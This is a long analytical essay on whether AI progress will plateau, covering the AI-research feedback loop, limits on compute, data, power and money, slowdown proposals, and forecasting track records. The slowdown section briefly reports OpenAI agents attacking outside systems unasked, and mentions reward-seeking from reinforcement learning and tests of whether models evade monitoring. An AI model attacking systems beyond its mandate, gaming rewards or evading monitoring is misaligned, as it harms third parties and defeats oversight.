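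The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, offers a more recent comparison. In April 2026, METR sorted the contest's improvements into those made by people and those made by agents, and in July Tom Cunningham surveyed ways to compare agents and people as spending rises. The contest is a useful test because every entry is timed the same way and its history is public. If cheap agents could replace good researchers at this kind of work, a contest open to anyone with an agent should be one of the first places where we see it. By August, AI had set records there without clearly speeding up progress.

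### Whether experiments need too much computing power

The main theoretical objection to runaway progress is that research needs computing power as well as thought. A company with a million automated researchers could have far more ideas than it could test.

In the feedback model, this changes how quickly R rises with A. Suppose thinking and experimental computing power count equally, so that R is the square root of their product. If AI increases the amount of thinking a hundredfold while experimental computing power stays the same, R rises only tenfold. The exponent on A then falls from λ to λ/2. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, growth slows by about 13% with each doubling of A instead of accelerating. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, R stops rising once all the experimental computing power is in use.

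Better software lets a company run more experiments on the same hardware, and better judgement makes each one more informative. The main question is whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If they have to test results on models as large as the newest ones, each experiment will cost more as those models grow.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, and got opposite answers from two reasonable methods. Researchers seemed to be an easy substitute when they measured total computing power, but the two seemed to be needed together when they measured how many experiments at the size of the leading models a company could run. Under the first result, a shortage of computing power would somewhat slow the feedback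 loop in which AI speeds up AI research, while under the second it would stop the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by Whitfill and Cunningham, discusses a newer model of whether this feedback could sustain acceleration.

OpenAI's data suggest that computing power is already scarce. To keep coding agents, the median survey respondent would give up 40% of the team's people but only 30% of its computing power. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the company had added both agents and computers, so it is unclear which was responsible.

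### How strong the loop is now

Naam's September essay distinguished several kinds of self-improvement, from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway loop that leads to superintelligence. He thought AI had made real progress on the milder kinds, but estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He doubted that even full automation would make it run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

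The feedback model gives one way to interpret this estimate. Let f be the strength of the loop, with 1 as the level at which it sustains itself. Naam's figure would put f between 0.1 and 0.2. A loop below 1 still helps. If human effort and computing power keep growing at a constant rate, then in the long run AI multiplies the growth of A by

1 / (1 − f)

At a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, progress is 11 to 25% faster than without the loop. OpenAI's 17% falls in that range, but this may be a coincidence, since AI was already helping with research during OpenAI's baseline period.

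Anthropic's figures suggest a stronger loop. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and this continues, f is about 0.4, so the loop would need to be only 2.5 times as strong to sustain itself. With Ord's lower speed-up of 1.4 and the same 80% share for AI, f would be about 0.24. These calculations make the large assumption that benchmark points measure A.

They also assume that the speed-up is permanent. Anthropic's researchers went from using AI occasionally to using it for most of their work within about a year, and such a large increase in use can happen only once. If it explains most of the speed-up, progress should slow again when there is little work left to hand over, unless better models keep raising the value of the work they already do. A year of data is too little to distinguish a one-time gain from a lasting one.

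## Limits on computing power, data, energy and money

No matter how much of the research AI systems do, a company still needs chips, electricity, training data and money to build its next model. All four have grown fast, and some of that growth can't last. Physical limits, such as the time a signal takes to cross a data centre, remain however much companies spend. Supply limits, such as a shortage of memory chips, ease as factories expand. Limits that companies or governments choose to set last only as long as they keep to them.

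### How many years of growth are left

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Much of the difference comes from better chips, since a dollar buys about 49% more computing power each year.

If an input grows by a constant factor, the time until it reaches a limit is

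years = ln(limit / present level) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The table applies this to four inputs. The limit for the largest run comes from an Epoch AI forecast. The other limits and the cost of a run are round figures for illustration.

| Input | Present level | Yearly growth | Limit | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 operations | 5 times | 2 × 10^29 | 3.7 |
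| Cost of one run | $1 billion | 3.5 times | $100 billion | 3.7 |
| Power of the largest data centre | 1 gigawatt (GW) | 2.3 times | 10 GW | 2.8 |
| World spending on AI chips and data centres | $1 trillion | 1.7 times | $10 trillion | 4.3 |

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, dates from mid-2025, so the period in the first row ends in early 2029. Raising a limit adds little time. Spending $1 trillion on a run instead of $100 billion, for example, would add only 1.8 years.

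Leading companies have grown this fast partly because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world total tripled. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate from a combined share of 20%, and the world total kept tripling, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

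For computing power to keep quadrupling each year, the world would have to multiply its spending on AI hardware by about 2.7 annually, even with chips improving at the current rate. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of everything the world now produces. Epoch AI concludes that this growth can't continue unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

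### Which limit comes first

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Expected by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW, spread over many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
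| Chips | 20 to 400 million, counted as Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Unavoidable delays within each training step | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Of the four constraints, latency is the closest to a limit set by physics. Training is a long series of updates, and each has to finish before the next begins. Within an update, data must pass through the network's layers in order. Adding chips reduces the time spent on calculations but not the time signals take to travel between chips.

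The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, an increase The Decoder compared to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power and chips were the biggest obstacles. The limit set by latency seemed distant, but if training runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would reach the low end of the estimate for that limit around the end of 2030.

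Epoch AI's later work still mostly concluded that growth could continue, but its reasons for doubt changed. In April 2025 it projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported that companies could probably get the chips and the money, but perhaps not the power. A white paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found continued growth feasible, but its most credible reasons for a slowdown included a loss of investor confidence and tight regulation, as well as shortages of chips or energy.

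Limits on the length of training runs could slow growth sooner. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a company does better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster.

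The other constraint is waiting time. A company can rent existing chips quickly, but a very large data centre usually takes one to three years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and a new chip factory takes longer. Each further tenfold increase in computing power therefore requires investors to commit money earlier, when they know less about whether it will pay off. Builders can beat these estimates, though. In that article, Meta's Hyperion site was expected in late 2029 or 2030, but it is projected to pass twice the capacity of today's largest data centre by January 2028, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures.

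A shortage of chips has already held back pretraining once. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 operations, which would have continued the trend from earlier GPT models, would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed chips for its users and experiments, and it trained GPT-5 with less pretraining than GPT-4.5. Its models still improved because reinforcement learning could raise their ability with less computing power.

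### Running out of text

In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much public human text exists. They estimated the number of pages in Google's index from how often common words appear in it, then multiplied that by the average amount of text per page. This gave about 510 trillion tokens. After removing low-quality text and allowing for some reuse, they put the useful stock at about 300 trillion, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

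The scaling formula gives a similar date. With 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token, training on D tokens takes 0.3 × D² operations. Training on the full stock of 300 trillion tokens would therefore take 2.7 × 10^28 operations. If training runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would reach that size around the beginning of 2028. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times the stock.

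Developers can train on the same text more than once, with diminishing returns. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured these returns in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) and found that U tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, are worth about

U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

tokens of new text. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes 10.5 times, and no number of passes more than 16 times. The estimate of 300 trillion already includes some of this gain.

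Models can also write training text, but a model that learns only from an earlier model's output performs worse than its predecessor. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Unusual content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits in different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the models deteriorated much less.

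Companies have no reason to throw the human text away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data each round with adding to it. For a simple linear model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it is 100 times as large. If the data accumulate, the error after n rounds is multiplied by

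1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. Experiments with small language models gave the same pattern. Text written by models is therefore not poisonous in itself, but these results don't show that it can replace new human text as a source of ability.

Practice environments do better because they add information from outside the model. If a model writes a thousand proofs and a checker accepts ten, those ten are reliable new training data. The supply of such data depends on computing power and on people who can build good environments. Tasks that no program can check have no such supply, so a shortage of human text would slow progress on them most.

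*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, combines these limits into one of the gloomier forecasts. It expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, just as natural text runs out. Matching the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that models already have, a major advance could be decades away. The arithmetic on computing power is plausible, but experiments have produced conflicting results about reinforcement learning. The forecast also allows for little improvement in training methods.

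### Electricity and equipment

The latest projection from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, was published in November 2026. It shows data centres using 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*), up from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.

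The projected total for 2030 averages 114 GW, so a single 16 GW training run would use a seventh of it while it lasted. The total grows by about 16% a year, while the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that doubling continued, one site would need all 114 GW in less than six years.

The delays the IEA lists all come from limited supply. Data centres wait for grid connections, and there are shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and the agency expects that some will never be built. More factories and power lines would ease these shortages, but that would take years. Growth is more likely to slow unevenly than to stop everywhere at once.

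### The market fall of autumn 2026

Investors could stop paying before any of these limits is reached. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), described worries about how companies would finance their data centres, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

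Funding was still available, however. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on the stock market two weeks after the worst day. In August, Epoch AI had studied Anthropic's expansion and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Customers were also still short of computing power. The price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% by May, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for model output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But AI spending now takes most of the big cloud companies' operating profit, so they have less room to increase it without money from lenders and shareholders.

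A fall in share prices would leave existing chips in place. Companies would first cancel or delay new data centres, which take years to build, so much of the effect on models would come later. Even constant spending would keep adding computing power. Suppose the world's stock of computing power has just tripled in a year and spending then stays flat. If chips improve 49% a year and none wear out, the stock would double in the next year, then grow 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold in the two years after that. If spending collapsed, growth would be much slower, and companies might have to use their chips to earn money from users instead of running experiments.

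In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower growth in computing power would affect ability. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that companies need computing power to find better algorithms. Under these assumptions, the steady growth of both time horizons and computing power from 2019 to 2025 implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power.

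Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months while computing power grows fivefold a year. If that growth slows to 2.2-fold a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would double every 14 months. At that pace, going from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take almost seven years instead of a little over three. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing power, Whitfill and colleagues found that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability could arrive seven years later than if the simple trend continued.

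The model assumes that AI research can't sustain its own acceleration, so it may overstate the delay if agents keep finding better algorithms. It is also based on a period when computing power grew alongside everything else, which makes it hard to tell how much computing power contributed. Still, the model gives a reason to expect that a funding crisis would slow progress for years without ending it.

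### Slowing down on purpose

Companies or governments could also choose to slow AI even if money, chips and power were plentiful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), partly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors and could improve faster than people's ability to understand and control it. His other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

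The plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed laws to control the pace. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that under two of the proposed measures, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next generation, and authorities could stop the training of models that lacked safeguards to match their abilities.

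A waiting period before new models can be used for research would barely slow today's progress. If a new model arrives every 180 days and makes research 10% faster than the last one did, a 90-day wait would reduce each generation's research by about 5%, because researchers could still use the older model in the meantime. The rule would matter much more in a runaway loop, where each model builds on the last, because it would allow only about four generations a year.

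Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The newsletter Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that outsiders can't verify the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when its safety work is finished. The company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, as a business risk.

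OpenAI has proposed that companies agree to limit training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants them to set a level of pretraining loss, used with other measurements, that none will go below until they can monitor models better. OpenAI gave no figure for the limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company argued that shared rules would protect cautious developers from falling behind competitors, and said that pausing the training of its most capable models in September had hurt it competitively.

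Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that a limit on loss alone would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he also objected that companies could game the measure and would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in unwanted ways. Kaplan prefers to combine ability tests, checks on whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors and waiting periods. A loss limit has one advantage over a cap on computing power. A METR researcher quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap would miss.

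Many people inside the industry support slowing down. The AI Daily Brief reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's September essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Other critics think the proposals are too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that the required tests and risk reports would force a reluctant company to change anything, and complains that evaluators have not received the full access companies promised.

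Governments and companies have so far not agreed to any limit on the pace of AI development. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though the text allows that its measures might later become law. The United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

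A deliberate slowdown could be hard to tell from a technical one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back what they developed. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release for about four months in 2026 and has since paused the release of some newer models. If several companies did this for longer, charts based on public models would flatten even while unreleased models kept improving.

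## Forecasts, surveys and their track record

Few surveys ask whether AI progress will plateau. Most ask when AI will reach some milestone, so a distant date may mean that respondents expect a slowdown, or only that the milestone is very hard to reach. Published estimates range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Estimates with the earliest dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

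### Panels and polls

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also asks superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that

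- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and
- costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it happened. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047. These dates all assume that it happens this century. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't is included, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s.

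The survey's forecasts also imply a slowdown. Panellists predicted METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. But the median expert gave only even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours in that time would mean doubling every two and a half to three years. Superforecasters gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2028, and the public by 2037.

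For an earlier survey, published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, questioned 475 people, mostly academics. 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. People can believe this and still expect steady progress from new approaches. Reasoning models were only six months old at the time, and it's unclear how many respondents counted them as a current approach.

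Anthropic compared its employees' expectations of AI with those of the American public. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from 11 to 23 August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 staff from 9 to 12 August. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. In a further survey of 7,613 adults in September, 44% of the public expected this.

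TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expected it to do so by 2027, compared with 38% of adults. Depending on the task, 19 to 40% of adults thought AI would never manage it, compared with no more than 2% of staff. This last question is the closest any of these surveys comes to asking about a permanent plateau.

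### Hassabis, Legg and Bengio

Between January and October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind moved the latest year in his AGI forecast from 2036 to 2029. In January he said AGI was five to ten years away, and by about the end of May he was saying 2030, give or take a year, according to Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). In October he said two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

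Hassabis's January definition of AGI was strict, requiring physical skill and every human cognitive ability, including the ability to originate a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He said systems were then "nowhere near" this, regardless of how many Erdős problems they solved. Marcus shares the definition and expects no AGI this decade. Hassabis has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so the change in tone may not come entirely from new evidence.

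DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has hardly changed his forecast in almost 15 years. At the end of 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, according to the Chinese site IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with 50% for "minimal AGI", according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Legg expects full AGI, which could also produce new scientific theories, three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

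Around the start of 2026, Yoshua Bengio said a stall in AI progress was possible but unlikely, and that it could cause a financial crash because investors are counting on regular advances, Landymore reported. That November, he told CBS News that progress had been "very rapid" and that some people were still in denial about it (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

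### How a trend-based forecast works

Other forecasters start from measured trends. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a good one to learn from because it has only eight parameters, and a reader can work through the main step by hand. It assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-curve:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(ln X − ln H)))

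X is effective computing power, which is hardware multiplied by software efficiency. H is the level of X at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases as models improve.

METR's researcher guessed a range for each parameter. For January 2026, f was between 25 and 50%, and 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2. Software was improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so X was growing 13-fold. With the middle of each range, the calculation goes like this:

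1. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation raises ln(f/(1 − f)) from −0.5 to 4.6, a rise of 5.1.
2. Multiplying by 1/v, or 2.85, gives the necessary rise in ln X, 14.6. Effective computing power must grow about two-million-fold.
3. At 13-fold a year, ln X rises by 2.56 annually, so this takes 5.7 years.

That gives the autumn of 2031. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | 99% automation |
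|---|---|
| None | Autumn 2031 |
| Automation responds quickly (1/v = 1.5) | Early 2029 |
| Automation responds slowly (1/v = 4.2) | Spring 2034 |
| AI could do 25% of tasks in January 2026 | Spring 2032 |
| X grows 3.6-fold a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale | Spring 2037 |

The full model runs many simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges, and its median date is in 2032. It also assumes that automation speeds up software research, that improvements get harder to find over time, and that growth in computing power slows from 2029. The median moves to 2034 if improvements get harder to find much faster than expected, and to 2036 if 1/v is above 3.6. The hand calculation gives 2033 when 1/v is 3.6, but by then computing power in the full model is growing much more slowly.

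A METR researcher concluded that any reasonable model predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The researcher's model takes continued growth in computing power and the number of researchers as an input, so its forecast can't be evidence that this growth will continue. No one could test the model on earlier data either, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

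### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also extrapolates trends. In August 2026 it published a forecast, based on only three numbers, of when a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that the milestone required a speed-up of 20. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. The top of the range in a METR study was a speed-up of only 1.2, though METR itself thought this too low. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029.

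In November the group changed its forecast much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI that a company would choose on its own over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. In November the group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

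Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. The most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of this by November below 4%. Simple extrapolations now gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the group kept only the simulated futures in its main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027.

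This last method is risky when so few simulations match. The fastest simulations may have been right, or the model may have a flaw that makes them wrong too. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

In METR's February model, the timing depends heavily on how much extra labour speeds up software research. In the middle of the model's ranges, doubling the labour speeds up research by only about 16%. Making research 1.7 times as fast would then take 12 times the labour, or 92% automation, which the hand calculation doesn't reach until 2029. Anthropic would be more than two years ahead of schedule. If doubling the labour instead speeds up research by half, 59% automation is enough, and the hand calculation reaches that in December 2026, so the same measurement would be no surprise.

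Other people who take fast progress seriously were more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's richer data supported a much smaller speed-up.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

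Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* reports that the median forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3% and AI experts said 8.6%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025.

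Forecasts from 2026 were also too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for METR's 50% time horizon already looked clearly too low. The prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal had arguably failed too, though the author found that case less clear than it first seemed. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected an 80% horizon of about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview's result of 3 hours 6 minutes came out on 8 May, before the survey closed.

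These tasks are all checkable, so the errors don't show that forecasters are too cautious about everything. Even a specialist can misjudge how much AI performance differs between kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports an earlier expectation that time horizons would be about four times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks. The actual ratio seemed to be about 20.

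Predictions of a plateau have done no better. Those who said in late 2024 that pretraining was stalling were right about OpenAI's pretraining loss, which barely fell until 2026. But those who concluded that ability would stall were soon wrong, because reasoning models kept improving it. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons, with its inflection point in June 2025, when the best measured horizon was about two hours. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this one left room for only one more doubling, to about four hours. By April 2026 the horizon had doubled three times, to at least 16 hours.

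Progress was at first slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. The scenario, published in April 2025, was presented as a fast case, and its authors' own central estimates were somewhat later. People took it seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, called that earlier scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what followed.

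By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario correctly predicted that automated coding would be the main development of early 2026. It put Chinese models about six months behind, and the measured gap was about seven months. But it also predicted that China would merge its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, which had not happened, and that the leading companies would be more secure than they were.

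An average pace can hide large differences. After an earlier grading put the average at 65%, Second Thoughts objected that the speed-up from AI, which drives the later part of the story, was at only 17% of its predicted level. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had pulled up the average. The project replied that AI companies' revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since passed the predicted level. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged the speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change must be because the speed-up is hard to measure.

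Forecasters also tend to revise in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracked a group of them and found that in 2023 and 2024 most moved their AGI dates earlier, and in 2025 most moved them later. Everyone in the group who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, likewise put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If forecasters weighed evidence perfectly, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision. Runs of revisions in one direction suggest that they give recent news too much weight or too little.

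### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the milestones.

| Forecast | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | Probably 2027 |
| Legg, September 2026 | Cognitive tasks that most people can do | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| METR, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
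| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |

Definitions can't explain all the differences between forecasts, since Hassabis has one of the strictest definitions and one of the earliest dates. The wording of the question also matters. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same odds that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the wording probably accounts for most of the 69-year gap.

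The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem in 2025. It asked what share of its panel would later choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress by 2030, then reported the answers as if they were the scenarios' probabilities. A prediction that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid progress" is different from a 25% chance of rapid progress. Comments on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised its report after readers objected.

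People also disagree about how much weight to give real work. Redwood Research estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, time horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check, but only a half to a third as long on typical tasks inside AI companies. The same model's horizons can therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, which is about two years of progress at the recent pace. That is much smaller than the gap between forecasts of 2027 and 2050, so people who forecast late dates must also expect progress to slow, or the last tasks in each occupation to be far harder than the rest.

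The effects of incentives and experience on forecasts are hard to separate. Anthropic's staff work for a company whose value depends on what people expect from AI, and people with high expectations are more likely to apply there. Well-known sceptics also have reputations at stake. But Anthropic's staff also have larger budgets for using AI and often try unreleased models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查：大多数员工相信到 2030 年 AI 能完成至少八成工作*. Experience seems to matter outside the company too. TecnoAndroid reports that 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it. Among Anthropic's staff, the figure was 96%.

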